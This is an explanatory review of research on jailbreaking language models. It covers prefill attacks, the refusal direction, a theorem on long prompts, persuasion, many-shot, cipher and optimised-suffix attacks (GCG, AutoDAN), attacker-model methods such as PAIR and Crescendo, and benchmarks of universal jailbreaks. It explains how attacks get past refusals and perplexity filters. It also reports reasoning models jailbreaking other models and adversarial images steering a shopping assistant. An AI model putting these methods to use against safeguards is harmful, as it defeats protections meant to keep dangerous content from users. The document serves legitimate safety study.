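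Two further experiments support this account. When Qi and colleagues forced Llama 2 without safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. When they forced the safety-trained version to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can set the opening of its replies. Other attackers have to find a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely, and Qi and colleagues point out that automated searches for jailbreaks often optimise for this.

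To fix this, they propose training on *safety recovery examples*, which contain a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The text is incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 256 such examples. Half of the time they left out the harmful answer, and otherwise they cut it off at a random point within the first 100 tokens. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

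| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, Qi and colleagues' requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair almost eliminated the forced-opening attack, but the suffix attack (a string of odd text that a program adds to the request) still worked about a fifth of the time. Shallowness may therefore explain only part of why suffixes work. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

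Two years later, most open models still had the weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of forced opening on 50 models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. On six large recent models, they counted a success if any of five variants worked. By that measure, the most effective kind succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several others, including Kimi K2 Thinking. Trying every kind brought the success rate close to 100% on nearly all the models. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. But forced openings don't explain all the harmful answers, because DeepSeek-R1 gave them for 83% of the requests when asked the same number of times without a forced opening.

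Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are a partial exception. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted forced openings best, though 75% of requests still succeeded when the attacker could try every opening. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 32 open models by their resistance to other jailbreaks. The safest three were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. But when Struppek and colleagues tested GPT-OSS without its reasoning stage, a forced opening worked more than 90% of the time, so much of its resistance may depend on that stage. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that forced openings usually damaged the safety of the reasoning more than that of the final answer, so a test that grades only final answers could miss this damage.

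A newer training method can also push the effect deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Over tokens 20 to 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard training, and the models also resisted forced openings better.

### The refusal direction

These measurements concern what a model writes. Other researchers have looked inside the model for what produces refusals. As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of thousands of numbers called an *activation*. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, and it may correspond to a concept. For example, activations might lie further along some direction when the text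 is in French.

A correlation like that doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test this, researchers change the activation along that direction while the model is running and see whether the output changes, which is called a *causal intervention*.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference as a candidate direction. Erasing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction hardly changed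 the models' scores on most tests of general ability, which suggests that refusal depends on something fairly narrow and separate from the model's knowledge.

Chat users can't edit activations, so linking the refusal direction to jailbreaks requires separate evidence. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix present, they drew on the suffix instead. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one very small model. Arditi and colleagues also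 caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, tested more jailbreaks on newer models. Instead of one explanation for all jailbreaks, they wanted to know why a particular one had worked. They start with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits each activation into many directions, which people can often label by looking at the text that triggers them. The method then goes as follows:

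1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request.
2. Estimate, for each token and direction, how much copying the original's value into the jailbreak run would move the model's first output token towards a refusal.
3. Make the most effective change, recalculate and repeat.

On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about six changes restored the refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In one case, a role-play prompt had got the model to explain how to acquire firearms illegally, and two changes restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept associated with harmless programming questions. The jailbreak had apparently weakened the signs of harm and made the request resemble a coding task.

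Kumar and Ahuja mostly judged refusal by the first output token, which can misclassify a reply. They also couldn't explain every change. For example, when they repeated the firearms analysis in an earlier layer, the last change needed to restore the refusal strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions.

Later work also suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety and those because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. These directions share a core, which may be why one direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found redundant features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses others.

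### A theorem about long prompts

Better training might fix all of these weaknesses. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that, under certain assumptions, it can't. They suppose that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), and they write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

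$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ is a badly behaved component and $P_+$ a well-behaved one. One can think of them as the model's imitations of nasty and decent sources in its training text. The weight $\alpha$ is the bad component's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small.

A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds of the bad component against the good one are

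$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker therefore wants text that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Suppose that each extra sentence of such text favours $P_-$ by at least $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the probability ratio. The odds then grow by a factor of roughly $e^\beta$ per sentence, so even a tiny $\alpha$ is soon overcome. Let $\gamma$ be a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. The theorem states that some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

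$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

A small $\alpha$ is a weak defence. With $\beta = 5$, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 3.5 sentences if $\alpha$ is one in a million and about 6.3 if training reduces it to one in a trillion. The attacker therefore needs fewer than three more sentences when the bad component is a million times rarer.

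The theorem assumes that the behaviour has non-zero probability, that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets. People often leave out the last two assumptions and summarise the result as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be elicited by a long enough prompt". The first assumption alone would rule out almost nothing, because a language model gives practically every sentence some non-zero probability. It is hard to check whether real models satisfy the other two, because nobody has a natural way to extract the components from a model.

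As a substitute for the bad component, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an unwanted trait. They then gave sentences sampled from this copy to the ordinary safety-trained version. Its behaviour turned bad after a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But the traits were disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which may be much easier to bring out than instructions for a weapon.

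With some extra assumptions, the result extends to other situations. A protective system prompt forces the attacker to add text in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh them. If the software generates $n$ replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only about $\frac{\log n}{\beta}$ more sentences.

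The theorem doesn't cover external filters. The closest case it covers is picking the best of $n$ replies, but that procedure must return one of them even if all are harmful, whereas a safety classifier can block every reply or reject the prompt before it reaches the model. A service can also limit the length of prompts, which Wolf and colleagues suggest may help. The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not that an attacker without access to the bad component can find it easily. It also covers only the next sentence of output, while a useful set of harmful instructions takes many sentences.

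### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The explanations overlap most clearly on compliant openings. An instruction that leads the model to begin by agreeing makes instruction-following compete with refusal and gets the model past the few tokens that safety training changed most. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, a compliant opening is much more probable under $P_-$, so it increases that component's weight. Similarly, *JailbreakScope* found that seven kinds of jailbreak, tested on five models, amplified internal components that favour an affirmative reply and suppressed those that produce a refusal.

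The two explanations differ on whether a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful. Mismatched generalisation suggests that it may not, because the disguised request looks unlike anything in safety training. Competing objectives suggests that the model does represent the harm but something else outweighs it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) supports the idea that the representation of harm weakens. It found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal measure of harmfulness, and that a correction derived from one type of jailbreak also worked against quite different types.

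Several other studies found the harm signal intact. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 experiment in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described by Kumar and Ahuja and by *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and a separate one for refusal in the tokens just after it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in role-play attacks the harm signal survives while the refusal signal weakens. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found the same pattern for forced openings, where a simple classifier trained on activations detected harm equally well whether the attack succeeded or the model refused. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that even when a suffix suppresses the final refusal signal,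 an earlier pattern associated with refusal often persists.

Both accounts are probably right about some jailbreaks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* assembled 10,800 attempts using 35 methods and trained classifiers to predict success from a model's activations. The classifiers worked well on the kinds of attack they were trained on but didn't transfer reliably to other kinds, which is evidence against a single mechanism behind all jailbreaks. For role-play and forced openings, though, the evidence now favours the view that the model represents the harm and answers anyway.

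Kwon's results also qualify the claim that only the first few tokens matter. When Kwon forced a reply's opening but restored the harm signal throughout, refusals returned to 41%. Restoring it in the first half alone did as well (42%), but restoring it only at the very start gave 9%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal strengthens as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is hard to read from the reply's own tokens, but it becomes clear if the experimenter inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So the model may have the information it needs to stop partway through a reply, but its training may not have connected that information to refusing.

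Qi and colleagues are more optimistic about training than Wolf and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because Qi's repair greatly reduced the success of particular attacks, while Wolf's theorem concerns the worst prompt that exists. Better training still helps if it only forces attackers to write longer or stranger prompts, since these take more work to find and may be easier for a filter to detect.

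Researchers have tested some of these explanations more than others on models from 2025 and 2026. Shallow alignment has the broadest support because Struppek and colleagues tested it on 50 open models. Kumar and Ahuja's analysis of model internals included Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, both from 2025, and *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) applied the single-direction attack to a model with 320 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues tested their theorem only on Llama models from 2023. Evidence about the strongest commercial models is thinner because outsiders can't read their activations. Developers also often put filters around these models, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the filter stopped an attack.

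## Which kinds of jailbreak have researchers found, and what did each show?

Jailbreaks differ in the weakness they exploit and in how much work they take. A person can write a story or an argument, a program can search for odd strings of text, and a second language model can hold a conversation with the target. Most of the foundational experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and attacked models that developers have since replaced, so their success rates are out of date. The experiments still help explain why jailbreaks work, especially where researchers compared a jailbreak with a similar prompt that lacked its key feature.

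### Role-play and persuasion

The earliest well-known jailbreaks, such as the DAN prompt, gave the model a role or put it in a fictional world. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts. They often combined several tactics, such as deceiving the model, claiming special privileges and setting the request in an imaginary scene. Most accounts posted jailbreak prompts only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

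Five of the prompts worked in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. About 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time on a new version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the new safeguard probably detected familiar wordings better than the tactics behind them.

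Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tried ordinary persuasion instead of the unusual instructions used in role-play prompts. They listed 40 techniques from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsements and threats, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of them. For each of 50 requests, they went through the list until a GPT-4 judge gave a reply the top score for harm. Within ten passes through the list, this worked on 92% of requests for Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-3.5. It never worked on two early Claude models in three passes. Logical appeals were among the most effective techniques, while threats were generally less effective.

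Ten passes through 40 techniques allow up to 400 prompts per request, so the 92% applies to a very persistent attacker. The comparison was also with the plain request, so some of the effect may have come from rewording alone.

A newer experiment, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), deals with the second problem by pairing every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 pairings of a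 model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The 51.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often these models give out dangerous instructions, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. The useful result is the difference between the two conditions, which was smaller than in their pilot study of GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning stage, where compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. Reasoning may have helped the newer models resist, and they sometimes identified flattery in their written reasoning. But the pilot also used an easier request, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning reduced the effect.

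The effect varied a lot between principles. Praise raised compliance only from 19% to 26%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from *commitment*, in which the user gets the model to answer a milder request before making the real one. Meincke and colleagues explain this by analogy with people, who try to act consistently with what they have already done. A simpler possible explanation is that language models are very good at continuing patterns, and after the first request the conversation contains an example of the model complying.

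*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a jailbreak that exploits models' tendency to treat academic papers on safety as authoritative. It succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

### Hundreds of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) exploited models' tendency to continue patterns. Their prompts contained a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. Each question-and-answer pair is called a *shot*. The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

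Claude 2.0 refused requests for violent, deceptive or otherwise forbidden content when the prompt contained five examples, but consistently complied when it contained 256. In a separate test, about 128 examples were enough to make every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, answer yes-or-no questions as a psychopath might.

Between those extremes, the effect grew in a regular way. If $n$ is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply follows

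$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value means a more probable harmful reply. $C$ sets the starting point, so it is large for a model that strongly resists the request. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and $K$ is its lower limit, however many examples there are.

Some invented numbers show how this produces what looks like a sudden failure. Suppose that $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. Every time the number of examples quadruples, the negative log-probability halves:

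| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1 | 36.8% |

Someone who tested this model with four examples would conclude that the attack doesn't work, although the trend was already under way. (The probabilities are for one particular harmful reply. The chance of getting some harmful reply is higher.)

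A defence can work by changing the terms of this formula. Anil and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training on many-shot attacks with harmless replies. Both raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same. In the invented example, doubling $C$ to 32 means that the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 36.8%. That may prevent the attack if the context window is too short for that many examples, but not if it is longer. Training that reduced $\alpha$ to nearly zero would make extra examples useless, and a $K$ of 5 would cap the probability at 0.7%, but none of the training they tried had either effect. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt worked much better, cutting one attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, but they didn't test whether it made the model less useful.

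Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law when models learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. They suspect that one mechanism is responsible for both the jailbreak and this harmless learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging the useful ability to learn from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster, so they needed fewer examples. The steady effect of extra examples also fits Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts.

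An attacker who wants weapon instructions presumably has no expert answers to use as examples. Anil and colleagues therefore left one topic out of the examples and asked about it at the end. The attack still worked if the examples covered many other topics, but failed if they all came from a single one. The attacker also needs a way to insert the false dialogue. Anil and colleagues used a programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users add a made-up conversation history.

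### Disguised requests

Anil and colleagues also translated the example dialogues into another language. This made the attack more effective but left the exponent about the same. They suggest the attack worked better because safety training had covered less text of that kind.

Other attacks depend entirely on such a disguise. Zeng and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Yuan and colleagues used ciphers, while Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues translated harmful instructions into languages rare in training data. These attacks exploit mismatched generalisation, as does the Base64 attack that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested.

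Stronger models can decode more ciphers, so each generation may be vulnerable to requests disguised in new ways. Developers can add translated and encoded requests to safety training, but they have to know which languages and encodings the model can interpret.

### Optimised suffixes

A person had to think up each of the attacks described so far. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this work. Their program leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a *suffix*, a string of around 20 tokens to add at the end.

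The search needs a number to improve. One could use the probability of a complete harmful answer, but there are many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them might be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues instead chose a short opening $y^\star$ that agrees to help and restates the request. For a request $x$ and a suffix $s$, the program looks for

$$\min_s \; -\log p(y^\star \mid x, s)$$

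A value of 20 means that the model has about a two in a billion chance of starting with exactly those words, while a value of 1 means a 37% chance. The program targets only these opening words and relies on the model to continue with the harmful content once it has agreed, which is the weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured. The opening restates the request because a program that targeted only a word of agreement might find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

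A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so the program can't test every combination. The method, *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), requires white-box access because it uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which single-token changes would help most. It tests a sample of these changes, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text usually looks like gibberish, with the occasional meaningful phrase.

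Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna 7B, an open model, and 84% with Llama 2 7B. The best earlier search method matched it on Vicuna but worked on only 35% with Llama 2.

They then optimised suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, and sent them to commercial models whose parameters they could not see. The table gives success rates on 388 requests in 2023:

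| Target | No suffix | Best short suffix | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

This *transfer* surprised people, including Zou and colleagues. The program had adjusted the suffix to the internal numbers of a few small models. The commercial models differed in size and training, and some split text into different tokens. Earlier automatic attacks had struggled even with full access to the model. Transfer did have a precedent in image recognition, where researchers had known for years that a picture altered to fool one classifier would often fool another.

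Because attacks transferred between models, keeping a model's parameters private gave little protection. An attacker could develop the attack on an open model instead. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, but that can't easily explain the results for Claude 1 or PaLM 2. Optimising a suffix too much reduced transfer, probably because the suffix became specialised to the models it was optimised on.

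When Zeng and colleagues ran GCG a few months later, it still succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 but no longer succeeded on any to GPT-4. They suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards after the method became public.

Later researchers have mostly studied why some suffixes transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench. How similar a new request was in meaning to the suffix's original request predicted very little about whether the suffix would transfer, and some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others. Two measurements based on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified predicted transfer better. A suffix transferred more often if it pushed the model's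 activations strongly away from that direction, and a request was easier to jailbreak if it activated the direction only weakly before the suffix was added.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that the more universal suffixes dominated the information that a few fixed tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn, drew from the rest of the prompt just before the reply. This supports Arditi and colleagues' evidence from a single suffix, which drew attention away from the harmful request. By interfering with this mechanism, Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the attack's success with little loss of the model's usefulness. The finding also helps attackers, because they could use it to make suffixes up to five times more universal.

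The search has also become more efficient. GCG gives every token of the target opening equal weight. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) gave more weight to the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which mostly concerned format, such as the words that begin a list of steps. On Llama 2 7B, success rose from 66% to 99.5%, while the average search fell from 534 steps to 41. Llama 2 was an old model by then, so the gain in efficiency matters more than the success rate. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI research agent started from 33 published methods and devised new search algorithms.

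The threat to the strongest models depends largely on transfer, meaning whether jailbreaks developed on one model also work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attackers have no black-box method for producing universal jailbreaks that work on large frontier models, so their main option is to develop them on open models first.

An optimiser has more freedom with images than with text because it can change every pixel by a tiny amount, which it can't do with a word, and people may not notice the difference. Zou and colleagues mention earlier attacks on models that accept images, in which targeting only the first token of the reply was often enough. Images can also reach a model without the user's knowledge. For example, Shayegani and colleagues describe a seller who hides adversarial content in a product picture so that a shopping assistant will recommend the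 product.

### Optimised prompts that people can read

Gibberish is easy to detect. A developer can measure a prompt's *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable:

$$\text{perplexity}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice between 12 equally likely options. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a median perplexity of 126 for ordinary user prompts. GCG suffixes for Vicuna 7B averaged 287,884.

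AutoDAN is a search for suffixes that don't stand out in this way. GCG repeatedly edits a string of fixed length, whereas AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does. It scores each candidate for the next token $x$ by

$$w \log p(y^\star \mid \ldots, x) + \log p(x \mid \ldots)$$

where the dots stand for the text so far. The first term rewards tokens that make the compliant opening more probable, and the second rewards tokens that read naturally. The weight $w$ balances the two. Where grammar leaves only one sensible choice, the second term decides. Where many words would fit, the search can pick the one that best serves the attack.

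Zhu and colleagues tested GCG and AutoDAN against a filter that rejected any suffix with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 96.4% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, which made them more predictable than most things users write. The filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. A version of GCG with an added penalty for unreadable text had a success rate of only 21.1% after filtering.

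The readable prompts also transferred better when the search used only one open model. Suffixes found using Vicuna 7B jailbroke GPT-3.5 66.1% of the time and GPT-4 29.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it lacked certain refusal phrases. They checked 600 replies by hand and found that this method overstated success by 9% to 15%, too little to explain the gap.

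Zhu and colleagues gave AutoDAN no examples of jailbreaks, but it found tactics that people already used. Some suffixes moved the request to a fictional city, a foreign language or a piece of computer code. Others added elaborate instructions about format. These two kinds of suffix correspond closely to mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, so AutoDAN provides some independent support for that explanation. The support is limited because the researchers sorted the examples into the two categories themselves, after the search produced them.

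### Attacks written by another model

A language model can also write readable prompts, and this doesn't require access to the target's parameters. MasterKey (Deng et al., 2023) learns from handwritten jailbreaks that have already worked. In PAIR (Chao et al., 2023), an attacking model proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's assessment, and then writes an improved version.

PAIR needed few attempts against a weak target. According to Wang and Qi, the original experiments reported 100% success on Vicuna with an average of 11.9 queries, but only 10% on Llama 2. When Zeng and colleagues gave PAIR 40 parallel attempts of three rounds each, it reached 30% on Llama 2 and 54% on GPT-4. The number of attempts again made a large difference.

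In PAIR, the target model receives each new prompt without the earlier ones, but an attacker can also spread a jailbreak across a conversation. *Crescendo*, by Russinovich and colleagues, begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden topic, asking for only a little more in each message. The model's earlier answers become part of the context. A safeguard that examines one message at a time may not detect the attack. Meincke and colleagues' result for commitment is good evidence that even one earlier step can affect whether a model complies.

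In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak another model, then let them converse with it unsupervised for ten turns. The study used nine target models and 70 harmful requests. The attackers could plan in reasoning that the target didn't see. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged the replies, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. An attack counted as successful only if a reply was detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

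The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Success varied widely with both the attacker and the target. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, compared with 12.9% for Qwen3 235B. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, but against Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2.9%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer only 4.3% of the time. Because this control used a single question per request, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from that of having several attackers and ten turns each.

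The attacking models mostly used familiar methods. They used flattery and rapport-building in about 85% of cases and educational or research framing in 69%, largely following suggestions in their instructions. Qwen3 often failed because it revealed its plans to the target. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, so an attacking model's own safety training can interfere with the attack.

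Using a reasoning model to write jailbreaks differs from earlier automated attacks mainly in requiring less skill. GCG requires an open model and some knowledge of optimisation, and Zeng and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to write persuasive prompts. Hagendorff and colleagues needed only a system prompt and access to a commercial reasoning model. People with no technical background could already write jailbreaks by hand, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise did so. A reasoning model can do this repeatedly and adjust to each reply.

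*A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that simple jailbreaks designed for chatbots are also highly effective against agents, which are models that can call tools over several steps. In one experiment it describes, putting a model inside a coding agent increased the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average.

### Changing behaviour without a secret

The first experiments on each kind of jailbreak tried to make a model do something it would normally refuse. None needed a secret in the context. The judges checked whether the reply contained harmful content or lacked a refusal, and did not compare it with any hidden text.

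Both Zhu and colleagues and Wang and Qi adapted their searches to leak system prompts, but had to change the objective. GCG works because the attacker can write a compliant opening without knowing the harmful answer that will follow. An attacker who wants the clinic's door code can aim for a compliant opening too, but can't aim for a reply containing 4271 without already knowing the code. If the assistant agrees to help and then invents a number, the attack has changed its behaviour without getting the secret.

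## How well do current models resist jailbreaks, and how serious is one that works?

Many early jailbreak success rates were too high because the judges only checked for refusal phrases, so they counted vague or useless replies as successes. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to catch these "empty jailbreaks". Its grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is, so an attack scores low if the model complies but gives a muddled answer.

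An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, even with a good judge. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes measuring the gap between a system's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also counts how often a model answers harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

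Another option is to measure how long a jailbreak takes, which can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones even if every model eventually breaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every frontier system could still be broken, but that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

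Developers worry most about *universal* jailbreaks, though the term has no fixed definition. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic uses the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Under FAR.AI's definition, a jailbreak that works only on requests about explosives can count as universal. It can also count if it works on only one model, because "universal" refers to the range of requests.

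### FAR.AI's tests of July 2026

FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. To build the attacks, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) split jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 components, such as a fictional document, a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. These components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its flaws) assembled another 500.

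The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state their harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests, which outside experts reviewed to check that they had little legitimate use. Trying every combination on every request would have taken over two million conversations for four models, so the team filtered in stages:

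1. Try each combination on 8 requests per domain, and keep it for a given model and domain if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
3. Run what remains on all 72 requests, and count a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

Three automated graders scored each reply on compliance, relevance to the request and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An attempt counted as a success only if it satisfied all three. The graders matched human labels on 89% of 600 replies. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones.

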